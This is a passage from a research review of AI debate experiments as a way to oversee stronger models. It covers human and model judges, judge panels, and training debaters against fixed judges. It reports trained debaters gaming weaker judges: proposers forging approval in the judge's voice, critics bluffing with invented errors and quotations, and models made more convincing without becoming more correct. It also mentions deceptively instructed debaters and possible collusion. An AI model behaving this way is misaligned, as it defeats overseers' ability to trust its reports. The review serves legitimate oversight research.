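With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, mediation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. The researchers suggest that a stronger judge can learn something from the conflict itself. The weakest judges, who benefited most from mediation, also contributed least, and in those cases an expert that wanted a wrong answer accepted would have needed to persuade only the other expert.

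## Experiments on judges with prior beliefs, and on panels of judges

A judge who accepts whatever two experts agree on does not resist either of them. Judges with prior opinions do resist, which can be sound caution or stubbornness. A judge who never changes her mind keeps all her initial answers, including the wrong ones. To tell caution from stubbornness, experimenters have to ask for her answer before and after the debate, and count how often she switches from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

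Suppose a judge's first answer is right with probability p. After the debate, she gives up a right answer with probability g and corrects a wrong one with probability c. Her new accuracy is

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)c

Suppose a judge abandons 10 percent of her correct answers after a debate and corrects 30 percent of her wrong ones. If her accuracy was 40 percent before the debate, it rises to 54 percent, but if it was 90 percent, it falls to 84 percent. The change in accuracy therefore depends on how much she already knew as well as on how well she judged the debate.

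### Disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges with strong views about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. They judged 121 claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and could cite web pages that the judges could not read. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

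| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

The two groups started out about equally accurate, so mainstream views were little help with these claims. Judges did significantly better after debate than after consultancy overall and in the mainstream group, but the difference was not significant in the sceptical group (p = 0.2).

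Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Mainstream judges abandoned 13 percent of their right answers after a debate and 36 percent after a consultancy. They corrected almost the same share of their wrong answers in each, 43 percent after a debate and 42 percent after a consultancy. When Rahman and colleagues grouped all the judges by initial confidence, they again found that judges abandoned significantly fewer right answers with debate, but they found no significant difference in corrections.

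Judges in Rahman and colleagues' study seem to have resisted consultants too little, although the researchers suggest that judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them. When a consultant argued against a judge's right answer, the judge gave up that answer about half the time. Overall, judges sided with the consultant 84 percent of the time when it was right and 63 percent of the time when it was wrong.

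Consultancy also made judges overconfident. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because some of debate's advantage may come from better and more practised judges. Everyone did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 people for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The rise from 63.2 to 70.1 percent is less open to this objection, because it was measured on the same judges before and after each debate.

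Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the claims while playing each of the human judges, with that person's background and beliefs. With a persona, GPT-4o was right after 78.5 percent of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3 percent when they did not, compared with 69.8 percent without a persona. But in debates, the personas did not make the model agree more often with the people it was imitating. It agreed with them 66 percent of the time with a persona and 68 percent without one. Developers therefore can't assume that a model with a person's profile will make that person's mistakes.

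For claims about the climate, the researchers used only model judges. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer sharply lowered the judges' accuracy, while their accuracy was steadier with debate. About four fifths of these claims were true, so a judge that called every claim true would have scored about 80 percent.

### Judges who know that the model is usually right

A judge may also start with a belief about the model she is checking. If the model is usually right, she has good reason to trust its answers, but this could make her bad at catching the wrong ones.

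An influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 399 of the conversations, all about factual questions. People who ended with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one, and people who sent none did best. On questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full, the length of the conversation made no difference.

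This pattern would arise if people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the others. Suppose a person knows 30 percent of the answers, and the model is right 70 percent of the time whether or not she knows the answer. Together they get 79 percent right (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), which beats the model even though she has checked none of its answers. The advantage shrinks as models learn what people know. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the reanalysis shows only that this strategy could explain part of the original gain.

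In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

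Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. This can be rational. For example, if research turns up a contradiction for 20 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones, someone who starts out 75 percent confident and finds no contradiction should become 78 percent confident. Research would find no contradiction for 80 percent of wrong answers, so confidence would usually rise even when the answer was wrong. Participants' confidence also rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their research did give them some information.

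But it did not make them more accurate than the model. GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer would have done at least as well as the participants, who were right on 74 percent without the list and 73 percent with it. When GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought that only 39 percent of the questions it suggested were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

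In a smaller experiment that came closer to debate, people who chatted with GPT-3.5 were right 69 percent of the time, and those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73 percent. GPT-3.5 alone scored 75 percent. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several turns, and they say one can conclude little from their null results about scalable oversight in general.

### Judges who start half right and half wrong

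Carro and colleagues chose ten subjects that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). They collected one judgment from each of 507 people and kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. To test one general belief, for example, they asked whether anyone had built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then asked which of two statements about American policy in the 1970s was right: that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it paid for research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, and the judge answered the policy question again.

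The table shows these results alongside those of model judges with no assigned beliefs. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge and protocol | Right before | Right after | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 | yes |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 | no |
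| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 | no |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 22 of 162 | 7 of 30 | yes |

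After a debate, people corrected wrong answers more than three times as often as they gave up right ones. After a consultancy, they did both at nearly the same rate, which suggests that they moved towards the consultant's answer whether or not the consultant was right. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 percent.

The gain from debate is significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests) and the loss from consultancy is not, but this alone doesn't establish that debate is better than consultancy. A rough test of the difference between the two changes in the table gives p of about 0.03 before any correction, and the final accuracies do not differ significantly. The result is fairly good evidence for debate, and it agrees with most of the earlier experiments with people.

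Debate helped the people with false general beliefs most, raising their accuracy from 20 to 44 percent, which is still worse than a coin toss. Accuracy among people with true beliefs rose from 62 to 70 percent. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, and the people who started lower had more room to improve.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to a related question. Other participants read the debate about American policy, for instance, and then judged a statement about a supersonic crash in 2000. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. The researchers say the effect appears to transfer, but the result is also consistent with no transfer.

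Keeping only the more confident human verdicts improved accuracy. In the debate and human deliberation experiments combined, 61 percent of all verdicts were right, compared with 74 percent of those made with at least 75 percent confidence.

### Model judges and assigned beliefs

The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* overstates the contrast. The models started out right on most questions. People gave up 11 percent of their right answers and corrected 35 percent of their wrong ones. At those rates, debate would lower the accuracy of any judge who starts out right more than about 77 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up right answers as often as people did. It corrected fewer wrong ones, but it had only 28 to correct, and these were probably harder questions.

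Three small open models did worse, though only Gemma 3 4B fell significantly, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The order of the arguments affected these models' verdicts more than anything else. Without assigned beliefs, Llama 3.1 8B judged 83 percent of debates correctly when the correct side's argument came first and 42 percent when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68 and 27 percent. A developer could catch many of these errors by showing the judge each debate in both orders and discarding verdicts that change.

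Carro and colleagues wanted judge models that started out wrong as often as right, so they gave them true or false general beliefs in their instructions. The instructions told the judge to respond authentically from its assigned belief and not to use its general knowledge, but also allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. This makes the results hard to interpret, because a judge that keeps a false belief may be too resistant to the debaters' arguments or may be following its instructions.

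Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy changed little with debate, going from 52.3 to 50.8 percent, but the effect depended on its prior belief. Accuracy rose slightly when the belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 percent when it was false. Consultancy did the opposite, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 percent with true beliefs and raising it from 11 to 21 percent with false ones, as one would expect of a judge that gives in to its only adviser.

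An assigned belief can strongly affect a judge. Without one, GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 wrong answers. With false beliefs, it still gave 33 right answers before the debates, but then abandoned 28 of them. The same model seems unlikely to judge arguments well in one case and so badly in the other, so the instructions probably explain much of the difference. Debate did significantly help two models with assigned beliefs, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 percent and GPT-4o's from 53.8 to 60.9 percent.

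Models with false beliefs were also more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Keeping only the most confident verdicts, which improved human judges' accuracy, would have made these models less accurate.

### Voting and discussion among people

To test the theoretical case for juries, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. They formed the groups after collecting the data, so the members never met.

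By majority vote, the groups were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. When votes were weighted in proportion to confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Both gains are significant (p = 0.028). Confidence-weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any method tested with people, but it beat simple majority voting by only two groups out of 72.

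Condorcet's theorem predicts much of the benefit of voting over a single judge. In the experiments that supplied the groups, individual judges were right about 59 percent of the time after a debate. If three such judges err independently, their majority is right about 63 percent of the time.

In another experiment, discussing a debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. People read the debate and then talked it over in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 percent. When a person discussed the debate with two models instead, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which is not a significant change.

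### Identical and diverse panels of models

The model panels had three or seven judges. In identical panels, every judge was Claude Sonnet 4. In diverse panels, the researchers picked each judge at random from five models and gave it a demographic persona. Every judge was assigned either true or false beliefs, and either group could be in the majority, but only by one judge (two to one or four to three). The table gives accuracy in percent.

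| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 identical judges | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 | not significant |
| 7 identical judges | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 | not significant |
| 3 diverse judges | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 | not significant |
| 7 diverse judges | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 | significant (p = 0.006) |
| 3 identical judges who must agree | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 | significant (p = 0.022) |

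The first four rows average the judges' individual answers, and the last row gives the panel's joint answer. Accuracy fell most when judges had to agree. Panels that failed to agree were counted as wrong, which may explain part of the fall, but only about 4 percent of panels failed. Identical panels of three that voted without discussion were 53.8 percent accurate, or 55.3 percent with votes weighted by confidence. Both results were significantly better than forced agreement, but neither was significantly better than the panel's answers before the debate. Panels of seven ended up no more accurate than panels of three.

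Identical judges tended to conform. In panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 percent, and both differences are significant. Judges that gave way to the majority were deferring to judges with no better access to the truth than they had.

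Carro and colleagues also suggest that wrong views may be more persuasive than right ones among identical judges. In panels of three identical judges, minority judges with true beliefs gave up the right answer 26 percent of the time, while those with false beliefs adopted it 18 percent of the time. This difference is not statistically significant, and it was reversed in diverse panels. The contrast between identical and diverse panels is significant with seven judges but not with three.

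The clearest benefit of diversity is that discussion helped seven diverse judges but not seven identical ones. About half of that gain made up for accuracy the diverse panel had lost during the debate. The cause of the gain is also unclear, because the diverse panels differed from the identical ones in both their models and their personas. Some of the added models were better at this task. Judging alone with assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each reached about 60 percent accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 51. To separate these explanations, researchers could give personas to identical models, mix models without personas, and compare each panel with its best member. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels, where it is most likely to help according to the theory.

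All these panels also judged fixed debaters, so even a clear gain would describe average performance, not the worst case.

### Whether debaters argue better for what they believe

If debaters find it harder to defend what they don't believe, a judge might learn something from how well they argue. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with four models and 145 questions of morality or opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They first asked each model for its own view several times, in different words, and kept only the questions on which all the models were consistent. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

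All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing the model's beliefs, it rated arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest this may resemble how human liars tell more elaborate stories, though they doubt the comparison applies to AI.

A simpler explanation for the result is that the debaters and the judge tend to have the same beliefs, so a debater that argues for its own view will usually win because the judge already agrees, even if its arguments are worse. The judge favoured the same side of a question in about 85 percent of its verdicts, whoever argued for it. Many of the questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, have an answer that most models would share. Carro and colleagues take the result as support for the idea that lying is harder than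 refuting a lie. This seems too strong, because the questions have no known right answers and the judge rarely changed sides.

The finding about how debaters choose a side is more useful. When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. Without a description, the models nearly always chose the side they believed. A debater's choice of side is therefore reasonable evidence of its beliefs only if the debater doesn't know the judge's views. Experimenters can ask for its answer before telling it anything about the judge, although a sincere answer may still be wrong.

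In the COVID-19 experiments, telling debaters about the judge's persona did no visible harm, but those debaters were assigned sides, so they could not switch to the one the judge preferred. Hiding the judge's opinions is harder during training, because a debater can learn them from the verdicts.

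## Training debaters to win against a fixed judge

A debater trained on a judge's verdicts can learn what the judge likes without being told. In a typical training run, the model writes several speeches on the same question, and the judge scores the debates that contain them. The training algorithm makes speeches that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It repeats this over many questions while the judge stays the same. The algorithm can't distinguish a speech that won because it was right from one that won because the judge made a mistake.

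### When acceptance stops meaning much

Suppose a share A of a model's answers is right, and a judge accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The share of answers the judge accepts is then higher than the share that is right by

At + (1 − A)f − A = (1 − A)f − A(1 − t)

This gap cannot exceed 1 − A, the share of wrong answers. A model can therefore gain at most 10 percentage points from the judge's mistakes if it is right 90 percent of the time, but up to 80 if it is right 20 percent of the time.

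Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how much of this gap training can produce when the model has no opponent. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou made it answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Training the model to give answers it would accept raised the share accepted from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent.

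In one run, the judge accepted about 96 percent of right answers both before and after training, but its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65 to 91 percent. Right answers went from being 1.5 times as likely as wrong ones to be accepted to only 1.07 times as likely. A frozen copy of the original judge showed nearly the same rise, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. Other judges were also fooled more often. A panel that accepted an answer only if models from three different families all agreed accepted 44 percent of wrong answers before training and 55 percent afterwards. This weakens the case that a diverse jury will share few blind spots.

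### Training on hidden stories

An opponent might prevent this by pointing out what is wrong with a convincing answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested this in 2024 on stories the judge couldn't read. A small model, Llama 3 8B, played both debaters. The researchers assigned the sides, so the model could learn to argue better but not to choose the right side. The model being trained wrote two versions of each of its speeches, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in that debater's answer at the end of the debate. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained on human verdicts to make it less confident and less likely to agree with a consultant.

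The trained debater beat an earlier version of itself in 82.5 percent of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained the same way also won more often, but the judge became no more accurate.

Training also led debaters to quote almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants seem to have quoted less, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from the first. When GPT-4o replaced the original judge, the debaters' win rates kept almost the same order (a correlation of 0.98), but the order of the consultants' win rates changed much more (0.51). The consultants seem to have partly learned what persuaded the original judge in particular.

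The debaters' rebuttals contributed little to debate's advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 68 percent of the time after a single consultancy, 72 percent when the experimenters averaged their verdicts on two consultancies for opposite answers, and 75 percent when they read both consultancies together. Debate added only 2 more points. The experiment was also a mild test of training against a fixed judge, because training rewarded debaters for quoting in a setting where quotations were useful evidence, and a small model had only two rounds of training to find worse ways to win.

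### Selection as a stand-in for training

Training is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to predict its effects in 2026. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model then scored the resulting debates. The researchers could now calculate what would happen if each debater drew n speeches at random and used the one that did best with the judge. In a pool of N speeches, the one ranked k-th from the bottom comes out on top with probability

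(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 answers and n = 10, the judge's favourite wins about 18 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent if the choice were random.

On programming problems, selecting answers for the judge's approval raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy even without a critic. A rebuttal round helped on both kinds of task but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

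Selecting the critic's speeches to win as well made no significant difference, which might suggest that training needs only a fixed critic. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary training runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. Both results could be right, because a proposer in a long training run has time to learn what a fixed critic always misses and, unlike with selection, can apply a trick learned on one question to all the others.

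To save money, Arcadia Alignment gave its debaters no private reasoning. This also handicapped the critics, who often announced several nonexistent flaws before they found a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to doubt them.

### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

The most thorough test so far is a series of training runs that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure the results. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

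The proposer wrote a solution, the critic replied to it, and the judge voted on whether the final answer was right. Both debaters could reason privately before they spoke. The proposer's reward was the share r of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r, with a penalty for critiques over a word limit. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer without a critic (the baseline) and another on the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts.

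They measured the quality of the judge's verdicts by the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table shows made-up verdicts on 100 answers, of which 75 are right.

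| State of the judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 85% | 0.58 |
| After the proposer learns to exploit it | 74 of 75 | 3 of 25 | 77% | 0.24 |
| After the critic learns to exploit it | 35 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 59% | 0.38 |

In the second row, the judge rejects almost no answers, but its accuracy falls by only 8 points because most answers are right. The MCC falls by more than half. The MCC also falls when the critic exploits the judge. This exploitation can't be detected from the proposer's win rate alone, because a stricter judge could also lower that rate.

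### What debate preserved

In the baseline, which had no critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, and the judge's MCC held up for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and that result.

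The two-point gain in peak accuracy is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 percent probability that debate's peak is higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The stability is more useful, because developers without the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so need a method that does little harm if they train for too long.

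Part of that stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. So after the same number of steps, the debate proposer had less chance to learn to exploit the judge. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much of the difference came from the critic.

The two proposers' behaviour suggests that the critic did matter. The proposer trained without one learned to write passages approving its own solution in the voice of the judge or the critic. About 90 percent of its solutions did this by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

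One of these solutions concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. Letters 1 to 9 arrive in order, and the secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first and counted the ways of leaving some of letters 1 to 7 in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the other letters are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, and adding these up over every set of letters that could remain gives 704. The solution also included made-up approval from the critic and the judge. The real judge retraced the steps, repeated the false assumption and accepted 128.

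With a real critic, the proposer stopped impersonating anyone, though it still took mathematical shortcuts. In one debate, it had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It turned this into a question about a cubic equation that must have three positive roots, but it imposed a condition too weak to guarantee them. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that at the proposer's minimum, about 15.86, the cubic has only one real root, so no such numbers exist. The judge could check this argument and correctly rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97.

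Kenton and colleagues also found signs that ways of fooling the judge generalise more easily than mathematical skill. A model trained on the true answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but the gap in reward was much smaller when they trained on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the model's behaviour on many others.

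### Keeping the critic from taking over

These results depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say accuracy then collapsed. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge during training unless the designers restrict them.

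The critic has a natural advantage because it can adapt its speech to a solution that the proposer can no longer change. The researchers see this as partly useful, since it forces the proposer to write solutions that can withstand any attack. But some attacks lacked substance. Even with word limits, critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution. With a 150-word limit, they became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

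A word limit removes one weakness the researchers already knew about. It also gives the critic less room to explain a subtle error, so the judge may miss a flaw that the critic has found. This is probably least harmful in proof-like tasks with short, decisive objections. A critic of a long research report might need several pages to show that its data don't support its conclusions.

### Why the critic stopped conceding

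The critic often agreed that a solution was right at the start of training but rarely did by the end, although its instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions. Critics instructed to present the strongest case against the proposer behaved the same way after training.

Training will discourage the critic from conceding, whatever its instructions, as long as objecting reduces the proposer's share of the judge's votes. Suppose a right answer gets 95 percent of the votes if the critic concedes and 85 percent if it objects. The critic's reward is the remaining share, so it earns 0.05 by conceding and 0.15 by objecting.

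A critic's objection then loses its value to the judge as testimony, as in the earlier example of the critic who always objects. A concession from an honest critic would still be good evidence that an answer is right, but the judge no longer receives any. If she keeps treating objections as she did at the start, she will reject many right answers. The judge in these experiments had some protection, because it was warned in its instructions that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions.

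A frozen judge has to rely on what an objection contains. Late in training, when critics couldn't find a real gap in a solution, they often complained that the problem was ambiguous, for example about whether it allowed complex numbers. Such a complaint suggests that the solution is sound, just as an objection to a program does when it includes no failing input, but the training doesn't teach a frozen judge to draw that inference.

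The loss of concessions also limits what we can learn about training from experiments with fixed critics. Much of the benefit that Elasky and colleagues measured probably came from judges copying a critic that was usually right. Under a reward of 1 − r, that critic would learn to object to everything, and copying it would be useless. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws, which might have reduced the penalty for honest agreement, but those preliminary runs did no better than the baseline.

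In their post, Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable, comparing it to a defence attorney who makes the best case for a client, guilty or not. They reason that users would see only the proposer's first answer, so the critic's lies don't matter if they lead to better answers. This is reasonable as long as nobody uses the trained critic to check answers after deployment. But the same model plays both roles, so the model that users will receive is rewarded for bluffing whenever it acts as critic during training. The experiments measured whether its answers were correct, which wouldn't show whether it also learns to bluff in other tasks.

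### A weaker judge and a right of reply

To see what happens when the judge depends more on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The proposer learned to exploit this judge faster. The critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Most of the critic's valid objections caught simple copying mistakes, and its false objections easily swayed the judge.

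With the weakened judge, the MCC and accuracy held up best when the proposer could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. The reply raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the stronger judge and no reply. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, allowing a reply showed no benefit.

In experiments with fixed debaters, rebuttals had hardly changed the verdicts. Sincere critics make fewer false objections, so a proposer has less to correct. Training critics to win can lead them to make more false objections, which makes rebuttals more useful. In these runs, the proposer also used capital letters and accusations in its replies, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics when it had both the objection and the reply.

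### Debaters with instructions to deceive

Kenton and colleagues also told some proposers to give a wrong answer and hide a subtle mistake in the solution. At first they obeyed, though clumsily. One wrote in its solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training continued, they ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because right answers earned more votes. Their accuracy eventually peaked about as high as that of proposers with ordinary instructions.

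The recovery also happened without a critic, so it doesn't show that debate corrects dishonesty. A critic again protected the judge better and led to higher peak accuracy. When the critic was also told to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge believed many of them. The proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy, but the judge's verdicts were worse.

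Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. An instruction is easy to train away when following it reduces the model's reward. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might behave differently, particularly if it gave right answers while being tested. The post adds that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters are really trying to win, since two misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

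### When telling the truth doesn't convince

In the main runs, the critic's reward stopped improving fairly early. To find out why, Kenton and colleagues trained critics against a fixed proposer, using the true answers. They rewarded one critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another only if it led the frozen judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting the solution or attacking it, and this critic improved slowly.

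So the model could learn to recognise wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may stick too firmly to its first impression, or that its votes may be too random to learn from. The task also made persuasion harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end in the right number. Even a judge that understood the critic's objection might therefore have to solve the problem again. In the theoretical protocols, by contrast, finding one false step is often enough to settle the debate.

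### Critics who exploited the judge while accuracy rose

Another team trained debaters on mathematics problems in 2026 and got a less reassuring result. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both proposer and critic, and the judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or a copy of the debater model. The critic spoke once or twice, depending on the run, and always spoke last.

The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the true answers, much as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. But in the runs where the critic spoke twice, the weak judge's verdicts worsened sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it began to reject correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. It also learned to agree in its first speech and attack in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.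 The same happened with the stronger judge, but more gradually.

Answers can become more accurate while the judge's verdicts get worse, because the algorithm compares answers to the same question with one another. Suppose right answers earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3, and a critic then learns to attack every answer, which lowers the averages to 0.3 and 0.1. The judge now rejects most right answers, so its verdict on any one answer is a poor guide to whether that answer is correct. But right answers still earn more than wrong ones on average, so training continues to favour them. If the critic became so effective that every answer earned almost nothing, this difference would disappear.

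Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The other team's models could already solve most of them, even with a limit of 768 tokens on each stretch of private reasoning and each speech. This may be part of the explanation, because a critic has few honest objections to make when nearly every solution is right, and it can improve its reward only by attacking correct ones. But difficulty doesn't explain why the judges differed. The critic quickly misled the weak judge, which had more to learn from it, but took longer to mislead the stronger judge, which was almost perfect at the start.

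The critic speaking last can't be the whole explanation either, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main runs, and the judge's quality did not decline. Speaking twice may matter more, because it lets a critic win trust before it attacks.

The word limit is the best-supported explanation, since Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic take over when they removed it. The other team's limit of 768 tokens per speech would allow several hundred words. If this explanation is right, the two experiments' results are largely consistent, with critics learning to exploit the judge unless something stops them, as Kenton and colleagues' short word limit did. It doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' unrestricted runs but kept rising in the other team's. The other team's runs lasted only around 100 steps, which may have been too short for a collapse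 to appear. That team also showed results from only one random seed and had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

Neither experiment used a protocol with a theoretical guarantee. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debaters and report that the debaters exploited the estimator or stopped saying anything useful. However, the models had only a billion parameters and may have been too weak to play the game properly. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues still called judge exploitation an open challenge.

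### What makes a judge easy to exploit

If a judge's weaknesses limit how far debaters can usefully be trained against it, developers need to know which judges stay reliable longest. That may depend mostly on the gap in ability between model and judge, or mostly on the judge's own quality. Kenton and colleagues' results with a weakened judge can't show which, because weakening a judge also widens the gap.

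Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training small models, without critics, against judges of different sizes and families. Wang measured how far each judge had been fooled by

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

where f₀ and f are the shares of wrong answers that the judge accepts before and during training. If a judge at first accepts 40 percent of wrong answers and later accepts 70 percent, it has been fooled on half of those it used to reject, so h is 0.5. The table gives results for the smaller of the two main models, which started out 33 percent accurate.

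| Judge | h late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 33% |
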